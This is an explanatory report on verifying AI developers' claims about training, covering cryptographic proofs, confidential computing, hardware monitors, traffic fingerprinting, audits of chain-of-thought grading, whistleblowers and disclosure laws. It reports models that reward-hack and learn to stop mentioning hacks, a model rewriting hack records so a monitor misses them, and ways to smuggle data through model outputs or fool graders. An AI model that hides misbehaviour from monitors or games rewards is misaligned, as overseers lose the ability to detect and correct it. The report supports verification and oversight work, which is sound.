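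Proofs about the finished model can provide some evidence that the training record lacks. In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Despite the system's name, the proof does not cover how the developer trained the model, so proving time does not depend on the length of training. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 131 seconds for 13 billion weights and 512 tokens, based on the sum of timings for separate operations on artificial data. An auditor could use such proofs to run membership inference tests on a model with secret weights, though the tests would be no more accurate than they are on an open model.

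### Proving properties of a dataset

A developer may want to prove something about its data without proving how it trained the model. In principle, it can prove any property that a program can calculate from the committed data, such as the share of text in each language or the absence of any document on a list of forbidden hashes. Both are fairly simple to calculate. Proving that no document contains dangerous biology is much harder, because the developer would have to run a classifier inside the proof.

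Xia and colleagues' survey gives an idea of the computing time required. DeepProve, a system for proving a model's outputs, handles up to 174 tokens a minute with GPT-2. At that speed, one server would take about 11,000 years to process a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. One company reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, at which rate the job would take about 600 years on one H100, or a month on 7,200 of them. An ordinary search with a model of a billion weights would take 58 days on one H100, but the Verifier would need access to the data.

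Someone who owns private records can use similar proofs to find out whether a developer trained on them. Suppose a bank publishes a commitment to its customer records before training, and the developer publishes a commitment to its training data. After training, the developer proves that it trained the model on the committed data and that a stated amount of that data overlaps with the bank's records. An auditor can check both claims without seeing either dataset. But if the comparison looks only for exact matches, a developer could avoid detection by changing one digit in each record. The comparison also wouldn't detect records used in an undeclared training run.

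### Proofs of unlearning

Akgül and colleagues propose an extension for a developer who has agreed to remove a record's influence from a model. The developer would repeat the affected training steps without the record, prove that it did so, and replace the old proof with the new one. This process could take a long time because each update depends on the ones before it. If the developer first used the record in step 100 of 10,000, it would have to prove about 9,900 steps again, which would take about 46 hours at 16.8 seconds each.

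A dishonest developer could try to avoid this work through data forging, which means keeping the old model and claiming it was trained on substitute batches. A proof that requires exact results would reject substitutes that only approximately reproduce the original training results, but a scheme that tolerates small errors might accept some of them. If the dataset contains an exact copy of the record, swapping one for the other leaves the gradient unchanged, so the proof would pass under either scheme.

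The public randomness in Wang and colleagues' zkUnlearner defends against such substitutions. If the developer has to commit to the reduced dataset before it learns the random numbers, it cannot put a substitute in the training step where it needs one. Near-duplicates of the record remain a problem, because an honestly retrained model can learn much the same information from them. The developer could also delete every copy, prove the new training run honestly, and keep using the old model in private.

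## Hardware that vouches for a training run

A developer can avoid the heavy computation of a cryptographic proof by using chips that sign a statement about the software they ran. The Verifier then has to trust the chips and the companies behind them.

### How a chip signs a report

During manufacture, the chip maker fuses a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature came from that chip. Nvidia's H100 uses such a key, according to Ansari. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. The hardware also computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads.

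The software then runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the machine. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the data centre's operating system never holds. The operator can start or stop the program but should not be able to read or change it.

To find out what is running, the Verifier sends a random number, and the hardware returns a signed report containing that number and the measurement. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the Verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches software it trusts, and that the random number is the one it just sent. The last check prevents an operator from replaying an old report.

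### One claim, from chip to Verifier

Suppose a developer claims, "We trained this model with this code on the dataset with this hash." The evidence for it could reach the Verifier as follows:

1. The developer submits the training code and the dataset's hash. A reviewer reads the code and calculates the measurement it should produce.
2. The developer starts the code in a TEE that covers both the CPU and the AI chips. Each produces a signed report.
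3. The code hashes the data as it loads each batch. When training ends, it compares the total with the declared hash.
4. The code hashes the finished weights and signs a statement that links the code, the data and the weights.
5. The Verifier checks the reports and the statement.

*Sentry* (2025) shows how the third step can work. The supplier of a dataset signs a hash of the whole set, and the software rebuilds that hash on the AI chip from the batches it loads. Training software normally shuffles the data, so *Sentry* uses a type of hash that the software can update one data point at a time.

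The Verifier has to trust everyone in this table.

| Party | What the Verifier trusts it to do |
|---|---|
| Makers of the CPU and the AI chip | Design chips without backdoors or serious flaws, and keep the signing keys secret |
| Factories and shippers | Deliver the chips unaltered |
| The makers' certificate services | Certify only the keys of genuine chips |
| Publisher of the approved measurements | Keep the list correct and up to date |
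| Reviewers of the training code | Notice code that reads undeclared data or ignores the declared data |
| Supplier who signed the dataset's hash | Sign the right dataset |
| Data centre operator | Leave the hardware alone |

The operator is the hardest party to trust, because it may be the Prover or a company that the Prover pays.

### Why a signed hash does not make data permissible

If all these parties do their jobs, the Verifier knows which dataset the program read, but not whether the rules allow it. The hash doesn't reveal whether the dataset is a virology archive or a collection of children's stories. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, the signature helps with subgoal 1.A (the declared training took place) but not 1.B (it complied with the rules), which still requires searching the data.

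A signed hash can show that data is permissible, but only if a regulator has already searched the dataset and put its hash on an approved list. The hardware could then confirm that the developer used the approved version. But the developer would need new approval for every change to the dataset.

### Confidential computing on many chips

Nvidia sells AI chips with TEEs and signed reports under the name "confidential computing". Its customers mainly want to keep their models and data secret from cloud providers, but a Verifier could use the same features.

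Frontier training needs thousands of chips, and support for protecting groups of chips has come in stages. NVIDIA introduced a mode for the H100 and H200 that protects eight chips together but leaves the links between them unencrypted. For the newer B200, NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes listed support for only one chip per protected environment. Users on NVIDIA's forum later reported working protected systems with eight B200s.

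Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance overhead of this protection. They ran the same training jobs with confidential computing on and off, on one server with eight B200s.

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
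| 41 billion weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, using only some of them for each token | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The extra time was spent encrypting the data that the chips exchange during every step. The protection did not slow the calculations inside each chip. Inference took only 1–3% longer with the right software settings. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and did not test whether the protection is secure.

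Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several servers, and their results cannot simply be extended to a large cluster. On these machines, confidential computing prevents a network card from reading an AI chip's memory directly, so data for another server has to pass through the CPUs. The encrypted connection between CPU and AI chip carries about 10 gigabytes a second, a tenth of what the fastest network cards can handle.

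Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected environment to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports it encrypts the connections among 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs. The system was in production by June 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises nearly the same speed as without encryption but gives no measured figure. A run on 1,024 chips, like that of Olmo 3, would need 15 such racks. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, includes an Nvidia talk on linking several machines and attesting dozens of chips as one system.

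Developers with older chips could use a TEE on the CPU alone. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes such a scheme for proving that training protected individual records. The CPU's TEE holds the model and applies the updates, while ordinary AI chips calculate the gradients. The TEE then recalculates a random sample of the gradients to check them. This avoids running the whole job inside the TEE, which would often be impractical, but the sample can miss a rare false result.

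### Signed pipeline records

Companies can also sign records of how they trained a model, and they don't need special chips to do so. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a record with six parts. The right-hand column gives examples of false entries that a dishonest operator could still sign.

| Part of the record | Contents | Possible false entry |
|---|---|---|
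| Data | Names, versions or hashes of datasets, and how the run sampled them | A list that leaves out one dataset |
| Code | Training scripts, settings files and their version | The published version instead of the one that ran |
| Software environment | Hash of the system image and versions of important libraries | A standard image instead of a modified one |
| Training settings | Hashed summary of the learning rate, batch size, seed and similar choices | Settings from another run |
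| Hardware | Hashed details of the chip type and drivers | A different type of chip |
| Run details | Start and end times, hash of the log and hashes of the output files | The hash of an edited log |

The operator signs the record, which includes the hash of the model file, so nobody can change the record or attach it to a different model undetected. But the signature shows only who signed the record, and an operator can sign a false one.

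Tan and colleagues designed the scheme mainly for companies that download models and software from others. Before such a company uses a model, an automatic gate checks the signatures, scans the files for malicious code, and then admits the model, blocks it or holds it for review. This helps against an outsider who swaps a file, but much less against a developer who lies about its own training. The paper reports no experiments yet, and Tan and colleagues do not claim the scheme covers every attack by an adaptive adversary.

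Hardware signatures can make false entries harder to create. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and AI chip sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded later. This prevents an operator from listing one program and running another in the same protected session. The operator can still train a second model outside the protected session, and the Verifier would need chip accounting to find that run.

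### A separate processor to watch the chip

Petrie and Aarne's proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would add a small "guarantee processor" to monitor the AI chip. This processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules and sign a certificate if the work complied. The developer could show the certificate to a Verifier without revealing the model or data.

In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way to the AI chip, so the processor can hash the training data without relying on the developer's software or the AI chip's internal security. It also controls the encryption keys for traffic between chips, so it can identify which chips are working together. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, so that it can check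 samples of the calculations.

A secure enclosure protects both processors from tampering. For claims about past training, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough if the enclosure shows signs of any attempt to open it. For promises about future training, the enclosure would have to permanently disable the AI chip as soon as it detected an intrusion, because an owner who no longer cared about detection could otherwise remove the guarantee processor.

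Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that building FlexHEG's parts into AI chips would take one to four years. The new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Replacing the network card with a FlexHEG version would be faster, because companies can fit one to existing machines. However, a card that needs to read the AI chip's memory would conflict with Nvidia's current confidential computing, which blocks such access.

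Both the Prover and the Verifier would also have to trust the guarantee processor. The Prover might worry that it leaks secrets, while the Verifier might worry that it ignores violations. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and use the majority result.

### Fingerprinting all traffic of a cluster

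Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They cite an April 2026 survey that found that no single technique can rule out hidden flaws in a chip when the opponent is highly capable. In their design, each side supplies some of the parts and can watch what the other side's parts do.

The equipment sits on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. It handles outgoing traffic in four steps:

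1. It overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message. If a field has to be random, both sides commit to a number before revealing it, and the device combines the two. Neither side can control the result.
2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could also carry a message.
3. A processor that the Verifier trusts hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the Verifier.
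4. An optical splitter gives the Prover a copy of this signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The splitter has no processor that anyone could reprogram.

The Prover stores the original data. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the Prover sends the matching records to a secure facility. The facility repeats the declared work and checks whether it produces the same traffic. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

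Nobody has built the device yet. The only measured speed comes from a Python simulation, and the other figures are estimates. The traffic and storage figures assume inefficient storage and 100,000 chips running at full speed to answer users' questions.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Speed of the Python simulation | 39 megabits per second |
| Outgoing traffic | 320 gigabits per second |
| Data the Prover stores in a year | 1,260 petabytes, on disks costing about €22.5 million |
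| Hashes the Verifier stores in a year | 200 petabytes |

The real device would have to be about 8,000 times as fast as the simulation. Cankaya and colleagues consider this feasible because others have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and programmable chips can hash data at more than 400 gigabits per second. They estimate that the disks would cost less than 1% as much as the data centre. A demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

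The main weakness is that a model's answers can carry hidden data. Even when a Verifier repeats the calculation, small numerical differences leave the Prover some choice over each token, which can hide about 0.1 bits. Across 200,000 fully used chips, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of this capacity. By faking hardware failures, the Prover could send only about a kilobit a day.

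The Prover can still train a secret model inside the data centre, but the scheme aims to prevent the results from leaving unnoticed. If the Prover used the secret model to answer customers, those answers should fail the replay, because the declared model would produce different ones.

Incoming data is a bigger problem for claims about training content. The device hashes it, but Cankaya and colleagues do not limit how much data a Prover can hide in ordinary user requests. At four characters per token, the 67.3 million tokens in the OLMo insertion experiment would take up about 270 megabytes, which would be easy to hide in a data centre's incoming traffic. A Verifier could also tap the connections between the chips to detect the use of hidden data. However, Baker and colleagues say it is an open problem to verify from such traffic that a cluster did only the declared work.

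### Clusters that both sides trust

The facility that repeats the work needs protection too. The Prover must be sure that its model and data cannot leave the facility, and the Verifier must be sure that the results are genuine. Shavit proposed a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues' list of future work includes building small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

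Such a cluster could be much smaller than the one it checks, because it only has to repeat samples of the larger cluster's work. Both sides could guard the building that houses it, and Cankaya and colleagues suggest controlling the building's connections with taps like those on the main data centre. The cluster could then use the same type of AI chip as the Prover, even if that chip isn't trusted.

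### Who could defeat the hardware

Ansari distinguishes three types of opponent. A company that wants to avoid a rule will mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware. Signed firmware and secure boot, which the H100 already has, can stop many of these attempts. A well-funded group outside government could also attack a few chips physically. A state could use specialist laboratories or, more seriously, have a flaw built into a whole production run.

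Researchers with physical access have broken commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs). Petrie and Aarne think software records backed by TEEs may still be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it difficult to hide a major effort to attack the hardware. They would not rely on these records alone against a state with unrestricted access to its own machines, and they expect that states could defeat even the best secure enclosures available.

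Ansari replies that the hardware does not have to be unbreakable. Inspectors would only need to be able to find traces of tampering, as in Shavit's scheme and in nuclear safeguards. Attacking thousands of chips one by one would also be extremely expensive. This approach is suited to dealing with a covert adversary, meaning one that cheats only if it expects not to be caught.

The argument is stronger for claims about compute than for claims about data. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP takes thousands of chips, so the Prover would have to tamper with many of them, but training on forbidden data may require tampering with only one server. Suppose 1,024 chips are spread over 128 servers that each train on an equal share of the data. One compromised server would process 0.78% of the data, almost six times the share inserted in the OLMo experiment. Inspectors who chose servers at random would have to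 check 116 of the 128 for a 90% chance of including the compromised one.

### The feasibility ratings of April 2026

Ansari based his ratings on published estimates, using the more cautious one when they differed. The table gives his ratings for the main ways of verifying claims with hardware or inspections, and for on-chip counters.

| Method | Rating in April 2026 | Main estimate behind the rating |
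|---|---|---|
| Verifying a workload in a TEE | Needs research | March 2024: not possible without seeing the customer's code or data. June 2025: no support for several AI chips at once |
| Training transcripts and re-execution | Needs research | March 2023: secure and efficient protocols still to be developed |
| FlexHEG | Needs research | June 2025: strong physical security could take several years |
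| Signed reports from chips | Near-term with commercial features; needs research to resist states | 2024: existing features do not protect the chip from physical attack |
| Counters that record a chip's operations | Needs research | January 2024: 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to spread |
| Requiring several governments to approve a run cryptographically | Speculative | February 2024 to July 2025: proposals without a prototype |
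| On-site inspection | Usable now | July 2025: no technological obstacles to regular inspections |

The June 2025 estimate about several AI chips is out of date, because Asad and Grunseid trained models on eight protected B200s a year later. That removes one reason for the low rating of TEEs. They still call for caution because the chips resist physical attack poorly and someone has to review the developer's training code.

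## Checking that a training procedure was followed

A chip can sign a report that a particular program ran, but a promise about training procedure may cover every program a developer runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example, all aim not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This rule is a useful test case because all three have reported training runs that broke it by accident.

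### Why developers leave the reasoning alone

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other models to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2025, OpenAI described using GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model during training on coding tasks. The advanced model had to complete a program so that it passed a set of tests, and GPT-4o was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests instead, which researchers call reward hacks.

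In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt at a task. Suppose the grader can see the model's reasoning and gives a lower score when the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can raise its score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If it learns to do the second, a monitor that reads the reasoning loses its best evidence.

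*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's reasoning. The following measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. Someone who counted only those terms would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating less. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

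If hacks became more common at the same rate as the signs of them, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, how often the model mentioned hacks stayed about the same throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacks less often.

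### Honest promises that turned out to be false

Accidents like Google's had already affected released models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

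*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (2026) describes two earlier cases. In the training of Opus 4.6, a separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. Anthropic noticed this error and disclosed it when it released the model, but the larger error continued into the training of Mythos Preview. The Claude Opus 4 case seems to have happened because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

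The same article praised OpenAI for apparently preventing such errors. But in May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found this by scanning its past training runs with an automated system it had built to detect the problem. GPT-5.1 Instant had come out in November 2025, about six months before the disclosure.

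Before these discoveries, employees of either company could have sincerely told an inspector that nobody graded the reasoning, and a perfect lie detector would have detected no lie. A Verifier checking a claim about procedure therefore needs evidence about the training itself as well as about the honesty of the people who describe it.

OpenAI found no clear sign that the accidents had made its models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, but pointed out a kind of damage that the published tests could miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had revealed a harmful goal in one in 1,000 of these, the grader could have discouraged such admissions by penalising only about 15 of every million attempts. Redwood's reviewer considered this unlikely, but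 the public evidence did not rule it out.

The review also concluded that OpenAI's evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of selective reporting, and a Verifier has to suspect this when the developer may cheat.

Testing the finished model cannot replace evidence about its training. OpenAI's overall score for how easily a monitor can read a model stayed fairly constant, but a model could stop mentioning one rare subject without affecting the score. Suitable tests may also not exist when a model is released. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because there was no benchmark for it yet.

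### What an outsider would need

A Verifier would first need the reward code for every run, including the instructions given to any grader model. Reading the code may not be enough, because an error elsewhere in the software can expose the trained model's reasoning to the grader. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* suggests reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the grader, and estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work.

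The sampling rule from the start of this subject supports that estimate. If 8% of episodes are affected, 100 samples have a 99.98% chance of including at least one. At 1.5%, the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the chance falls to 78%. At 0.01%, it is 1%, and the Verifier would need about 23,000 samples for a 90% chance. A program can search that many inputs for text copied from the reasoning, so rare errors are a smaller obstacle here than in a corpus that experts have to read.

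A dishonest developer could evade such a search by giving the grader a summary of the reasoning, or a number calculated from it. The article's other suggestion, which would work better against this, is for the Verifier to change the reasoning in randomly chosen episodes, leave everything else the same, and check whether the reward changes. Graders that are language models may score the same episode slightly differently each time, so the Verifier has to repeat the test often enough to distinguish a real effect from this variation.

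The Verifier could also sample by environment (a set of tasks and the code that scores them) rather than by episode. A developer's teams write many environments separately, and a mistake in one can affect all its episodes. If there are 1,000 environments, checking a few episodes from each would catch any error that affects every episode in an environment, even a rarely used one. But the Verifier would need a complete list of environments, and a dishonest developer could make the penalty apply only to certain episodes, which a few checks could miss.

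The Verifier also needs proof that the code it inspected is the code that scored the run. A signed run record can link the two if the Verifier trusts the signer. Without a trusted signer, the developer could commit to a log of all episodes, with the reasoning and reward for each, and the Verifier could recalculate the rewards for a random sample. This takes much less compute than repeating the training, but it does not show that the logged rewards are the ones that changed the weights. To check that, the Verifier would have to re-run some of the updates. Existing methods for doing so are weakest for reinforcement learning, which Choi and colleagues' protocol excludes.

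Finally, the Verifier needs a list of all the runs the promise covers. Google's accident happened in a run that would be too small to show up in an account of the company's chip-hours. A promise limited to released models would exclude such runs, but a developer could then train a small model with the forbidden penalty and use its answers to train a larger one.

### How finer rules require more evidence

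The promise can mean several things. The table starts with a version that is fairly easy to test, then adds requirements that bring it closer to what developers want to achieve.

| Rule | Additional evidence needed | What the parties could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The grader never receives the reasoning | Reward code and the inputs to the grader | Which text counts as reasoning |
| The reward never depends on the reasoning | Tests with altered reasoning | How large a change in the reward counts |
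| Nobody selects training data by its reasoning | Data filters and the origin of all fine-tuning examples | Whether leaving out an example penalises it |
| Nobody changes the training because of what the reasoning revealed | Code changes, meeting notes and interviews with staff | How direct the influence has to be |

Even the first rule requires deciding what counts as reasoning. Developers usually give the model a separate field to reason in, but Claude models sometimes reason partly in the answer, which the grader has to see. Training a model on its answers can also change how it writes the reasoning in the separate field, although the grader never sees that field.

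A training run can break the first rule without breaking the second. In an online discussion of Anthropic's error, one commenter argued that it should have had no effect, because code could check the results of the affected tasks without considering the reasoning. Another replied that graders often have broader instructions and could easily mark a model down for stating that it intended to cheat. The error broke the first rule either way, but whether it broke the second depends on what the graders did with the reasoning.

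Anthropic's report also contains examples of the later rules. Some of the company's fine-tuning data came from transcripts of earlier models, and the filters that selected it had access to the reasoning. Anthropic lists this as an exception to its practice of not training against the reasoning, but another developer might not consider it a violation. The company also says it does not train directly against its monitors but sometimes changes the training in response to what they find. To check whether this breaks the fourth rule, a Verifier would have to find out why an engineer made a particular change.

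A limit of 10^25 FLOP is much simpler than a rule about training procedure. The parties have to agree on how to count operations, but they don't have to consider anyone's motives. When they try to define more precisely what a procedural rule should prevent, the definition often depends on facts that the software does not record.

### A ban on certain AI research

These problems are greater when the rule forbids a whole type of activity. Some proposed international agreements would ban research that makes AI systems more capable, because better training methods would make limits on computing power less effective. In June 2026, Scher listed 28 mechanisms that could help verify such a ban, without deciding exactly which research it should cover. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how declared chips are used,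 and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Research can take much less computing power than the training runs it improves. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s would perform that many operations in under four days. Eight H100s have half the computing power above which the draft treaty in Rahman's study would require registration, so a secret laboratory could do a lot of useful research without using a registered chip.

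A method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model, and some important innovations help much more at large scale. A secret laboratory would therefore want access to a large cluster, which inspectors are more likely to know about. Scher suggests reviewing all the training code on monitored clusters for new methods that could have come from banned research. This would make the results of that research harder to use, though it would not stop the research itself.

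Scher gives automated code review the highest priority for declared organisations. An AI system would read the organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. This could protect trade secrets and cover far more material than human reviewers could read. It has the same weaknesses as AI review of training data, including the risk that someone manipulates the reviewing model.

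An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how manipulation could work. Mythos Preview was asked to rewrite records of reward hacks so that Anthropic's training monitor would be less likely to flag them. With one attempt at each record, it got none of the hacks below the level that Anthropic treats as a severe issue. When it could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, it got about 40% below that level. The experiment used training records rather than research code, but it is a further reason not to give the organisation access to the reviewing model.

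Inspectors could also place full-time auditors inside the organisation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. A resident auditor can notice when a team's daily work does not match its official project. However, auditing AI research is harder than inspecting a plant's fixed pumps and valves, because a researcher can run a forbidden experiment in an afternoon on a rented server.

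Organisations are more likely to accept a duty to keep records and hand over the ones that inspectors request than to accept resident auditors. These records could include meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs. Inspectors could compare the records with the products the organisation releases, or require a signed ledger of code so that nobody can rewrite the history later. Records give weaker evidence than resident auditors because the organisation decides what to write down. An employee can describe an experiment to improve a model's capabilities as a test of its safety, and the description may be partly true.

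The cheapest option for declared organisations is to have at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that they know of no banned research in progress or planned. Scher compares this to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the heads of American companies to certify financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. He expects the signed statements to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, who could choose the signatories or keep them uninformed.

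Signed statements would also have missed the accidental grading, since five employees could sincerely have signed the same false statement. The statements would be more informative if each signatory had to describe what they had checked, such as which graders and on what date, because a Verifier could then test those details.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees can reveal deliberate violations that leave no useful technical trace. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say that how well they work depends on the number of people involved in the violation and those people's loyalty. As a rough illustration, if each participant independently has a 2% chance of reporting the violation, the chance of at least one report is 98% with 200 participants and 18% with ten.

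Large amounts of secret compute are again easier to detect than a small change in procedure, because more people have to be involved. A hidden data centre needs builders, technicians and suppliers, but one engineer may be able to let a grader see the model's reasoning. A dishonest developer can select loyal people or divide the work so that few of them understand its purpose, which makes the chance of a report lower than calculated.

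Rewards and protection can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For an international agreement, Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum matters because an employee who exposes a secret government project risks much more than losing a job.

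Inspectors can interview staff without waiting for someone to volunteer information. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to question staff at a facility. By interviewing several people separately about the same project, inspectors can look for contradictions and learn which records to request. The main weakness is that some people lie well. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so Scher would use a suspicious result only as a reason to investigate further.

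Both methods will have fewer witnesses as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher expects that these systems could eventually do nearly all of it, in which case a secret project would need chips but hardly any human experts. But inspectors could monitor the AI systems they know about much more closely than they could monitor people, because this raises fewer legal and moral objections, though it would not help with systems hidden from them.

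### How deep an audit can go

Auditors can combine these methods to different degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest, which the paper describes as not yet feasible, involves continuous verification that should withstand deliberate deception by the company.

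A short audit of the promise about reasoning could check the reward code and a sample of grader inputs for one model. This would probably have caught Anthropic's 8% error, since nobody was hiding it. An auditor who suspects deception would also need proof that the samples are genuine and the list of runs is complete. Passing the short audit would therefore give a rival state little reason to trust the company.

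### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a company can exploit a test whose conditions it knows. From the 2009 model year, the company sold cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used inputs such as speed, steering-wheel position, air pressure and engine running time. It turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

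Researchers from West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment inside. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that wanted to know how clean American diesel cars were and was not looking for fraud. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times.

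The measurements did not show why the emissions were so high. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. Californian regulators tested them again, and the emissions were still too high. The regulators made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat the emissions tests. This was more than a year after the road tests and about seven years after the first cars went on sale.

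A developer could use the same principle to write a grader that penalises the reasoning during training but ignores it when it detects an audit, for example because the altered reasoning no longer matches the answer. To catch this, the Verifier should also check rewards that the developer committed to before knowing which episodes the Verifier would choose. If the inspected grader's scores for the original episodes differ from the logged scores by more than random variation can explain, the developer has to account for the difference.

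A penalty stops operating when training ends, so no one can observe it operating afterward, as they could still measure Volkswagen's cars on the road. The Verifier therefore has to collect the evidence during training, or at least make the developer commit to it then.

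## What disclosure laws require and who checks the answers

Several laws require AI developers to make statements about their training data or safety procedures. None requires a developer to commit to its data before training or to give anyone a training transcript. The main evidence is a document that the developer writes.

| Law | What the developer must publish | Who can act on a false answer | Maximum penalty |
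|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (enforceable since August 2026) | A summary of the content used for training | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's AB 2013 (in force since January 2026) | A high-level summary of the training datasets | The state's attorney general | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under the general law on unfair competition |
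| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | A safety framework similar to California's | The state's attorney general, alongside a new oversight office | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

### The EU's training summary

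The EU rule covers every general-purpose AI model on the European market, including open ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form developers must fill in. Their answers must cover all stages of training, but the required detail varies with the type of data.

| Type of data | What the developer discloses | What it can leave out |
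|---|---|---|
| All text together | One of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | The exact size and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names of "large" ones, which exceed 3% of all the public data of that kind used in training | Names of smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has licences, and for text, images, audio or video | The licensors and the works |
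| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones that are publicly known, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Websites the developer crawled | Names of the crawlers, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and all individual pages |
| Users' data | Whether it used any, and from which services | The amount |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it | The amount |

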